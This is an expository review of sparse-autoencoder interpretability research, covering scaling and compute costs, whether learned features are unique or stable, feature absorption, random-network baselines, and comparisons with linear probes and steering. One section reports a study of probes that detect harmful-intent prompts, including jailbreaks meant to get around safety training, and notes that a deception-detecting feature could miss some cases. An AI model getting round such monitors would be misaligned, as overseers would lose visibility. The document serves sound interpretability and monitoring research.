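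Here C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. At C = 1 the error is about 0.15, so an SAE for one layer trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still miss around 15% of the variance in that layer.

The two fits put the floor at 0.09 and roughly 0.18, and no realistic value of k reconciles them. Both floors come from extending a curve, and no one has observed a dictionary reaching either. Gao and colleagues found that including a floor substantially improved both fits, which counts against the argument a supporter could make that the true curve keeps falling slowly without one. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so reaching it will take more compute as models grow.

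### Rare features and a 10,000-fold bill

Average error is a poor measure of how well a dictionary captures rare concepts. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah used San Francisco to estimate how many rare features a dictionary might miss. The 13-million-feature dictionary had features for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops there and which streets cross. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred shops, streets and parks, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer.

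Olah called these features a possible "dark matter", after the matter that astronomers can't observe directly. He thought they might make up the vast majority of a model's features, though individually less important. He also thought the rarest might be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough.

A rough estimate shows what finding them would cost. Templeton and colleagues note that the compute for training an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training tokens. A hundred times as many features multiplies the cost of each token by 100. If each new feature is 100 times rarer, the SAE also needs 100 times as many tokens to see it equally often. The bill for one layer therefore rises by a factor of

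100 × 100 = 10,000

OpenAI trained its 16-million-feature SAE on 40 billion tokens. A version 100 times larger would have 1.6 billion features and need 4 trillion tokens, so it would take 10,000 times as much compute. Covering 100 layers would take a million times as much compute as today's dictionary for one layer. That would be less than the compute used to train the model only if today's dictionary takes less than a millionth of it. Templeton and colleagues gave no such figure, but they expected that getting all the features in all layers would take much more compute than training the model, and wrote that this "won't be tenable". If the price of computing halved every two years, it would take about 27 years to offset the 10,000-fold increase for one layer.

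This naive estimate depends on four assumptions. The table shows how much the factor for one layer would change if each assumption failed on its own.

| Assumption | What could break it | New factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens grow in proportion to features | Tokens grow as n^0.65, as in the GPT-4 study | 2,000 |
| The SAE checks every feature on every token | A router sends each token to a small part of the dictionary, so the cost per token rises only 10 times | 1,000 |
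| The training text is a random sample | Researchers choose text in which the rare concepts are 10 times as common | 1,000 |
| Each rare concept has its own feature | The model combines more general features | Possibly close to 1 |

The exponent 0.65 describes how many tokens an SAE needed before its average error stopped improving. An SAE can reach that point without learning the rare features. Gao and colleagues warn that the trend can't continue indefinitely, because the SAE would eventually have almost no tokens from which to learn each feature.

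Both research groups suggested routing, also known as a mixture of experts. If it worked as well as in the table and the 0.65 exponent held, the factor would fall to about 200. Choosing the text helps most when researchers care about one subject. San Francisco's coffee shops come up more often in text about the city, but an SAE that must cover every subject still needs text about all of them.

The last assumption matters most. A thousand general features can form about 166 million groups of three, so a model might represent a coffee shop as a combination of features for cafés, a neighbourhood and a style of decor. It would then need far fewer features than Olah's argument suggests. But the model must still store the facts about each shop somewhere, and Olah suggested that memorised material may have many very rare features of its own, though nobody has an accurate count.

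Dictionary training has become more efficient. In June 2024, a month after Templeton and colleagues reported 65% dead features, Gao and colleagues got the share down to 7% in a 16-million-feature dictionary for a different model by changing the SAE's starting weights and adding a term to its training loss. This was ordinary engineering, and it would leave more than twice as many working features in a dictionary of the same size. But by the estimate, efficiency would have to improve by several orders of magnitude, which Olah wrote didn't seem totally impossible but was very uncertain. So in 2024, finding all the rare features with an acceptable amount of compute still required a method that nobody had.

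### Dictionaries that span several layers

Multiplying the compute needed for one layer by the number of layers may count some features several times, because a model can spread a single feature over several layers. Templeton and colleagues called this problem "very fundamental" and did not know how to solve it. One response is the cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to reproduce what a layer's neurons compute from their input, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of many later ones, so a feature spread over five layers can be one dictionary entry instead of five.

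A cross-layer transcoder needs a separate table of weights for each pair of layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training these dictionaries, calculates the size for a Llama model with 16 layers and about 1 billion parameters. With 48 times as many features per layer as the activation has numbers, the transcoder has about 27.4 billion parameters. Separate transcoders of the same width for each layer would have about 6.4 billion in total. The ratio is (L + 1)/4 for a model with L layers, so it rises from about 4 for 16 layers to 25 for 100. The cross-layer version therefore needs more parameters unless it can work with far fewer features.

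Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with their own method of splitting the weights. They replaced all four of the small model's neuron layers at once. With each method's usual training, splitting the weights raised the loss less than either cross-layer or single-layer transcoders with the same number of active parts. This clear lead disappeared when they trained the methods on the same objectives, although the transcoders did well mainly on the objective they were trained on.

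They also increased the size of each dictionary. The number of working transcoder features grew almost in proportion, while the number of working parts in their own method stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 over an eightfold range of capacity. They attributed the growth in the transcoders to feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. Similarly, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Some of the extra compute for a larger dictionary may therefore go toward dividing concepts that the smaller one already had. If so, the need for billions of features is partly a product of the method, and a better method might need much less compute.

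Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a whole model and retained performance equivalent to 8–27% of its training compute, compared with 10% for a single layer of GPT-4. But their model is tiny by current standards, and the result is fragile. They searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unnecessary parts. After 20 steps, the model's predictions held up fairly well, but after 160 they bore no resemblance to the original's.

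### What the remaining error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use "dark matter" more broadly than Olah, to mean everything an SAE fails to reproduce. For published SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, they tried to predict each SAE's error from the activation with a linear map, which computes each predicted number as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

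The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues were surprised by how predictable the error was, and took it to mean that SAEs largely miss whole regions of the activation space. The part of the error that the map explained shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably contains the features that larger dictionaries find.

The remaining, nonlinear part, by contrast, stayed about the same size in the middle layers examined while dictionaries grew by multiple orders of magnitude, when the number of active features was held fixed. Larger and smaller SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same tokens.

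The nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues put the two parts of the error into the model separately, each raised the loss in proportion to its size. So even if the nonlinear part is unstructured noise, which Gao and colleagues had mentioned as a possible cause of the floor, we can't leave it uncaptured on the grounds that the model ignores it. The nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer ordinary features. An SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on it alone reproduced its input less well, and found features that were less interpretable, than one they trained on the linear part.

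Another possibility is that the dictionary is fine but the SAE chooses the wrong strengths for its features. To test this, the researchers kept the dictionary and used a slower, more accurate method to find the strengths. The nonlinear error fell only slightly. It fell more when they predicted it from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model, which suggests some of the missing structure spans several parts and is hard to detect from one layer.

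### Curved features and the error floor

An SAE represents each feature as a direction, which may be wrong for some concepts. A model could place the days of the week around a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. An SAE can cover the circle with many narrow features, each for a short arc. Each added feature lowers the error a little, and because days of the week are common, adding one may reduce the loss more than learning a feature for a rarely mentioned coffee shop.

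Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the error on a curved feature falls as m^−β when the SAE spends m directions on it. If β is greater than α, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its size N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as

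D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary 100 times as large finds only about 37 times as many features. Finding 100 times as many would take a dictionary about 360 times as large, which would raise the cost estimate further. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many of a dictionary's 100 million directions that the dictionary found only 3 million features.

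Nobody knows the true values of α and β. The α in this example is the top of a range that Michaud and colleagues derived from the scaling of language models and called highly speculative. The β comes from artificial spheres on which every point is equally strong. When they let the strength vary, as it seems to in real models, the SAEs stopped adding directions after about two per dimension, and the problem disappeared. In real SAEs for a Gemma model, they also found few of the nearly identical directions they would expect if the SAEs were using many directions to cover a curve. This evidence favors the harmless case, but they leave the question open.

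Curved features might not require a new science either. Olah argued that most interpretability methods would need little change as long as features still add together and scaling a feature still makes it stronger or weaker. If not, he wrote, researchers would have to start over.

More money alone seems unlikely to remove the floor, since the nonlinear error did not shrink as dictionaries grew. But a wrong assumption can still be easy to correct. The original SAEs penalised the sum of feature strengths, which made them underestimate the strength of every active feature. Templeton and colleagues believed that this did significant harm no matter how much compute they used. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the k strongest features, and the underestimation disappeared.

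A similar change might remove the rest of the floor, but none of these studies found one that does. To test whether the floor comes from an assumption about features, researchers could compare a new kind of dictionary with a standard SAE that has the same size and number of active features. If the nonlinear error fell sharply, the old assumption was causing much of it. The result would be more convincing if they also reported how much of the model's training compute each dictionary preserves.

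## Check whether the features are the model's own

Even if the error floor were removed and a dictionary reproduced every activation exactly, it could still divide each activation up differently than the model does. A €12 restaurant bill may be for a €5 soup and a €7 salad, or for a €4 coffee and an €8 sandwich, and the total alone doesn't show which. Dictionary learning similarly infers features from their totals, so researchers need a reason to believe that only one set of features fits.

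### When only one dictionary fits

Dictionary learning assumes that each activation h has the form

h = Dz + ε

D is again the dictionary, z holds the strengths, at most k of them nonzero, and ε is noise. Researchers observe only h. The dictionary is identifiable if every other dictionary that fits the activations equally well, with equally few active features, has the same directions up to order and scale. Order and scale don't matter, because nothing changes if we renumber the features or double the length of a direction while halving its strengths.

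The classical guarantees require directions that overlap little. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two directions, from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same line. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that if D is known and h is an exact sum of k of its directions, no other sum of k or fewer gives the same h, provided that

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

If two different sums of at most k directions gave the same activation, some group of at most 2k directions would cancel out to zero, which can't happen when the directions are close enough to right angles. With μ = 0.1, the rule covers up to five active features. Learning D as well requires varied data, because no amount of data can separate two features that always occur together in the same proportion.

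Real dictionaries have too many directions for this rule. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies dictionaries of 4,096 directions for activations of 768 numbers, with 40 features active at once. In a dictionary this size, μ must be at least 0.033, so the rule can cover at most 15 active features. That doesn't mean 40 is too many, because the rule allows for every combination of directions, including those that never occur. A less strict classical condition requires the directions in each small group to be nearly at right angles as a whole, but there are more than 10^96 groups of 40 to check.

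Nelson and colleagues therefore consider only the combinations that occur in the data. They prove that two separately trained SAEs must learn nearly the same dictionary and strengths if these combinations satisfy the condition, the data are varied enough, and the reconstruction error is small.

### One feature or two

A two-dimensional example shows how training can lead an SAE to learn the wrong features. Suppose a model stores "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a blue square produces the activation (1, 1). An SAE with no offsets can describe this activation as two features with a strength of 1 each, or as one diagonal feature, (0.71, 0.71), with a strength of 1.41. Both descriptions are exact, but the sparsity penalty grows with the sum of the strengths, which is 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second. Training therefore favours the diagonal feature, even if the rest of the model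 uses colour and shape separately. An SAE that limits the number of active features also favours the diagonal feature, because describing a blue square that way takes one feature instead of two.

A bigger dictionary can make this worse. Suppose blue things, squares and blue squares are equally common. A dictionary of two directions needs "blue" and "square" to reproduce all three exactly, and the strengths add up to 1.33 on average. A dictionary of three directions can also include "blue square", which lowers the average to 1.14.

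Dorrell (2026) points out in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the same argument works for any input that activates two features. A third direction pointing straight at the activation describes it equally well with less total strength. An optimal dictionary of unlimited size could have a separate entry for every input. This splitting stops earlier only if the data lie along a few straight lines from a central point. When Dorrell trained a dictionary on points that form a cross, it used only four of its 30 available directions.

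Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such compounds in real SAEs. They asked whether any SAE contains a unique, complete set of units that can't be broken down further. They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by moving features from one SAE to another. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding features of this kind to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so it had left things out.

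To test whether the features of a large SAE break down further, researchers trained a second SAE on its 49,152 feature directions. The second SAE described each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, split into directions for science, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the simpler parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

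So the small dictionaries were incomplete and the large ones contained compounds. The second finding is less certain, because the simpler directions explained only 55% of the variance in the originals, so the Einstein feature may contain something that its parts don't capture. Leask and colleagues also studied only two fairly small models, and they don't know whether a basic set of units exists.

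### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the features belong to the model, changing the seed shouldn't change them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with different seeds on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each SAE had 32,768 features and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the two SAEs' features one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They did this once by comparing the weights that detect each feature and once by comparing the directions that rebuild the activation. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

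Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Across nine seeds for the small model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10.

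There are two possible explanations, and they point to different kinds of obstacle. Paulo and Belrose blame the training, which can get stuck in any of many solutions that are only locally best. If so, a better training method might always reach the same dictionary, and the problem could be engineering. Alternatively, several dictionaries may fit equally well, in which case better training wouldn't help.

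Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for the second explanation, but also reasons to worry less. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and used a looser definition of a match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half reappeared nearly every time, and 10% almost never did. These unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, mostly on word fragments and punctuation. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

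Although the individual unstable features didn't reappear across seeds, together they covered much the same region of the activation space, like two grids laid over one field at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, confining 20 of those features to a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 nearly every time, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows how ambiguity can produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

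More training data helps up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for a Gemma model with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. But reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have settled. They also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as both amounts grow, but the proof assumes identifiability. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features stopped falling at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

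The choice of SAE affects how many features are unstable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, only 0.3% were unstable in the original design, which penalises the sum of the features' strengths. But its reconstruction was worse, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89% with about the same number of active features. The features in a stable dictionary may still not be the model's own, because every seed can lead to the same mistake.

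### Features with unexpected gaps

Feature absorption is a mistake of this kind. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE feature for a Gemma model that seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S". That component was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly, which compensated. When the researchers removed the component, switching off the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

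The sparsity penalty explains the gap. Suppose a specific concept, such as the word "short", occurs only together with a general one, such as starting with S. Let p be the probability that both are present, and q the probability that only the general one is. Let δ run from 0, where each concept has its own feature, to 1, where the specific feature has fully absorbed the general one. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the average sum of strengths is

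p(2 − δ) + q

This sum falls as δ rises. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial test, the general concept was present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, absorption lowers the sum from 0.30 to 0.25. The SAE they trained on these data absorbed the general concept, though it had recovered all the features perfectly when they occurred independently.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and found more of it in wider dictionaries. It also occurred in the original, more stable design. Absorption is a serious flaw for safety because a feature that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on one particular kind of deception.

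More computing power can't fix this as long as the training objective stays the same. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary can't contain both "dog" and "labrador" if "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, unless the two share one direction. The dictionary must either split "dog" into breeds or have a "dog" feature that doesn't activate on labradors. The proof concerns an idealised version of the original SAE. A different objective can reduce the problem. In 2025, Bart Bussmann and colleagues reported that Matryoshka SAEs, in which small groups of general features are trained to reconstruct the activation without the rest, had less absorption but slightly worse reconstruction.

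### Features from untrained networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by asking a language model to describe each feature and then checking how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs for Pythia models of many sizes and for versions of the same models with random weights. An untrained network has no learned concepts to find. Yet in many settings its features scored about as well as the trained model's, and the SAEs reconstructed its activations about as accurately.

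A likely reason is that an untrained network still gives each word its own random list of numbers, so an SAE can find a readable feature for a particular word. Such a feature reflects the text rather than anything the network learned. In a similar comparison in 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that an untrained model produced many features for single words and others they couldn't interpret. Someone who read the features closely could therefore tell the trained and untrained models apart, even if an average score didn't distinguish them. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and measures of how abstract a feature is.

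Their result shows that a high score is weak evidence that features from trained networks are real, though it doesn't show that they are illusions. Stability across seeds may be a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on an untrained GPT-2, few features reappeared reliably, even though many had convincing descriptions. But absorption also happens across seeds, so a dictionary could pass both tests and still misidentify what the model uses.

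### What two theorems rule out

Researchers look for circuits as well as single features. A circuit is a group of parts of a network that together do a particular job. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard circuits are to find in simple layered networks. A typical task is to find the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 10^301 possible sets.

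Many interpretability tasks are provably NP-hard, including exact dictionary learning. Many remain intractable even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small, and some do even when an approximate answer is enough. But some less ambitious tasks are easy, such as finding a working circuit with at least one neuron it can't work without.

These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to analyse, but they don't establish whether trained networks are. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved around 1990 that deciding whether a network of three neurons can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete in general, yet engineers still train networks with billions of weights. A sceptic can fairly reply that engineers train networks to predict well and have no comparable reason to expect circuits that are easy to find.

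In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a result about causal abstraction, a formal test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. The result applies to ordinary networks as well. In the test, researchers choose a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace part of an activation with its value from another input, and make the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. The network passes if the two outputs always change in the same way.

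According to the theorem, any network passes the test for any algorithm if the map may be any function and some fairly mild assumptions hold. An activation usually still contains all the information in the input, so a complicated enough map can itself carry out the algorithm. In experiments, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", although the models couldn't do the task.

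Most researchers allow only linear maps, and the theorem doesn't apply to those, so their results are not meaningless. But the test depends on the assumption that models store features as directions, and passing it can't confirm that assumption. If researchers also allow nonlinear maps, to account for curved features, they need another rule for deciding which maps are too powerful.

### Ways to settle on one dictionary

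Supporters of SAEs can point to several ways forward, such as designing SAEs for identifiability. Nelson and colleagues first allowed features to have negative strengths, so that one direction can serve for a concept and its opposite. They then added a penalty for overlap among directions that are active together, and finally had the SAE revise its selection of active features in five steps. The table compares pairs of runs by the average similarity of their directions and by how many of the features active in either run were active in both.

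| SAE | Artificial data: similarity | Artificial data: active in both | Pythia-160M: similarity | Pythia-160M: active in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 11% | 0.81 | 40% |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 49% | 0.87 | 63% |
| With overlap penalty as well | 0.93 | 49% | 0.86 | 53% |
| With five steps as well | 1.00 | 99.7% | 0.80 | 38% |

The artificial data came from 4,096 random directions with 40 active at once, far more than the 15 that the simple rule can guarantee. The full method still made the runs agree almost perfectly, so crowding alone doesn't rule out a unique answer. On the language model, however, the full method was the least stable of the four versions. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining barrier is the training procedure, but it may also be that real activations are not sums of 40 directions. Their theorem guarantees close agreement only when the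 reconstruction error is small, and the full method's error was 0.001 on the artificial data but 0.148 on Pythia.

Combining features from runs with different seeds is a less demanding remedy. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had fewer unstable features than a standard dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. This method filters out features that depend on a particular seed but keeps any errors that all the runs share.

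Dorrell's theory can help with shared errors, because it predicts which patterns come from the method. For instance, if a dictionary has no general feature that contains more specific ones, that isn't evidence that the model lacks one. Dorrell checked about 3,700 features of an SAE for GPT-2. No pair violated the conditions for an optimal dictionary on the kind of text used for training, but some did on French, German and computer code. Researchers could use the check as a simple warning that a dictionary doesn't suit new data, but it can't identify the model's features.

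Another option is to change the model to suit the dictionary. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark (2025) kept an SAE fixed and slightly retrained the language model around it. This recovered 30–55% of the predictive performance lost when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's own activations. If a company deployed the retrained model with the SAE in place, the dictionary would be part of the model, and it would matter less that training the SAE with another random seed would have produced a different dictionary. But the retrained model is no longer the one researchers set out to understand, and its later layers may still combine the features in ways nobody can interpret.

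Finally, features may not need to be unique. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. Engineers similarly split a force into components along whichever axes are convenient. This works as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on which dictionary is chosen. If a feature reliably detects fraud, it doesn't matter that another dictionary lacks it. But a claim that a model has no feature for deception does depend on the dictionary, because one trained with a different seed might have such a feature.

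### Which kind of obstacle each finding shows

The strictest results limit particular methods, and a proven limit on a method can leave a missing principle or a missing measure behind it.

| Finding | Kind of obstacle | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The sparsity penalty rewards absorption and compound features | Proven limit on that objective, and a missing principle for what should replace it | An objective that keeps general and specific concepts apart without knowing them in advance |
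| Dictionaries differ between seeds and sizes | Undecided between engineering and a missing principle | Runs that agree on a real model, or proof that several dictionaries fit it equally well |
| Untrained networks yield features with high scores | Missing measure | An agreed test that detects what a network has learned and uses |
| No fast method finds the smallest circuit in every network, if most theorists are right | Proven limit on a goal that is broader than necessary | Easier tasks, or methods that work on trained networks |
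| Any network matches any algorithm if the map is unrestricted | Proven limit on the test, and a missing measure | A justified rule for which maps to allow |

Nobody has shown that several dictionaries fit a real language model equally well, so the differences between dictionaries are not yet a proven limit on near-complete coverage. The dictionaries compared so far all leave out part of the activations, and none is known to be the best possible for its size. A supporter can therefore still hope that better training will lead to a single answer. But a supporter who plans on that would have to explain why the method that came closest on artificial data did worst on Pythia.

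## Check the method against simpler tools

If a dictionary can be useful without being unique or complete, a forecaster can also ask whether it is useful for a particular task. That requires a baseline, the result a simpler tool gets on the same task. In one comparison in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), an SAE scored 0.917 out of 1 at detecting concepts in text, and a program that only counted words scored 0.914.

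Reconstruction scores can't replace such a task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, when much of the research aimed to improve reconstruction, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The newer designs detected concepts only slightly better than the older ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

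The usual baseline for detection is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations with labelled examples to detect one concept. It computes a score

s = w · x + b

where x is the activation. Training sets the weights w and the offset b so that s is high when the concept is present. An SAE probe does the same with a few of the feature strengths f in place of x. Since the SAE computes f from x, f can't contain more information. But a probe that uses every number in x may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so. Google DeepMind's interpretability team therefore expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data.

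In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team reported a test on prompts with harmful intent. They trained the probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with kinds of jailbreaks and innocent requests that were not in the training data.

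The score was the AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training prompts. About 20 features together could, and they also did well on new prompts of familiar kinds, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

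Part of the loss came from imperfect reconstruction. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations lost only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The larger loss matters for safety monitoring because dangerous cases are most likely to arise when prompts are unfamiliar.

The SAEs did help to clean the data. A feature that was active on question marks showed that only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting them. Correcting this also helped the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates how useful the SAEs were.

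Smith and colleagues concluded, partly from other groups' negative results, that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field. Their team cut back its basic research on SAEs as an early step in a wider change of strategy. But they cautioned that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", so they could not say which flaws future SAEs would still have.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

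A single task may suit SAEs badly, so Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They measured how much someone with five standard classifiers would gain by adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, so the test results couldn't influence the choice. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

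With plenty of clean data, an SAE probe was the chosen method for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then tried four harder conditions, in which they expected SAEs to have an advantage:

- as few as two training examples
- classes so unbalanced that one made up only 5% of the examples
- up to half of the training labels corrupted
- test data that differed from the training data, for example because it was in another language

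In the last two conditions, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe. SAE probes gave no overall improvement in any of the four conditions. One feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on the French translation, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Some early gains disappeared when the baselines improved. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed linear probes on one task when the SAE probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the linear probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' share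 fell to 8.7%.

In another case, an SAE feature exposed errors in a well-known grammar dataset by responding to ungrammatical sentences that the dataset labelled as correct. A linear probe also flagged such sentences, but the SAE feature classified them considerably more accurately.

### Steering, and a reply to AxBench

Researchers can also use features for steering, which means changing a model's activations as it writes so that a chosen concept appears in the text. Wu and colleagues compared ways of doing this on two Gemma models, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score was

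3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any rating was zero. A fluent, relevant answer that only partly includes the concept therefore gets 1.5, and one that leaves it out gets nothing.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
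| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The SAEs were clearly worse at steering than prompting was, but linear probes, which were among the best detectors, steered even worse. Wu and colleagues introduced a method, ReFT-r1, whose results show that a single direction can steer fairly well if it is trained to steer. They attributed the SAEs' poor scores partly to the published descriptions of their features, which were written by a language model and tended to describe particular words instead of broader ideas.

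In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They replaced the published descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had given their posts. For each forum, they looked for features that were active mostly in posts with a given tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and tested at most the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

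The reply also presented choosing a separate steering strength for each feature as a change, although Wu and colleagues wrote that they had already chosen it for each concept. The larger difference is that AxBench tested concepts sampled from a list, whereas the reply tested concepts for which an SAE had an unusually good feature. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, and the new ones may be easier, since prompting also did better on them. The reply therefore shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that SAEs match LoRA on the same concepts.

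One finding does support the view that features are more than correlations. When Jørgensen and Hansen stopped screening features for their effect on the output, performance fell only modestly. Features chosen because they were active on the right posts usually also pushed the model towards the right subject.

Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench, answered in June 2026 with a rap song that mocked both SAEs and his own preferred methods. In his notes to the song, *Methodological disaster zone*, he points out that SAE work tends to end up using supervision, even though the main attraction of SAEs was that they needed none. He estimates that retraining Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which several of these studies used, would cost $210,000–350,000 in computing alone, and argues that thousands of small supervised models would be cheaper than one large SAE. Anyone can reuse published SAEs for free,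 so the cost objection is strongest for a new model that has none.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and found that SAEs with clearer features tended to steer better. They measured clarity by how well a language model's description of a feature predicted where the feature was active. The rank correlation between clarity and steering was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the clearer of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

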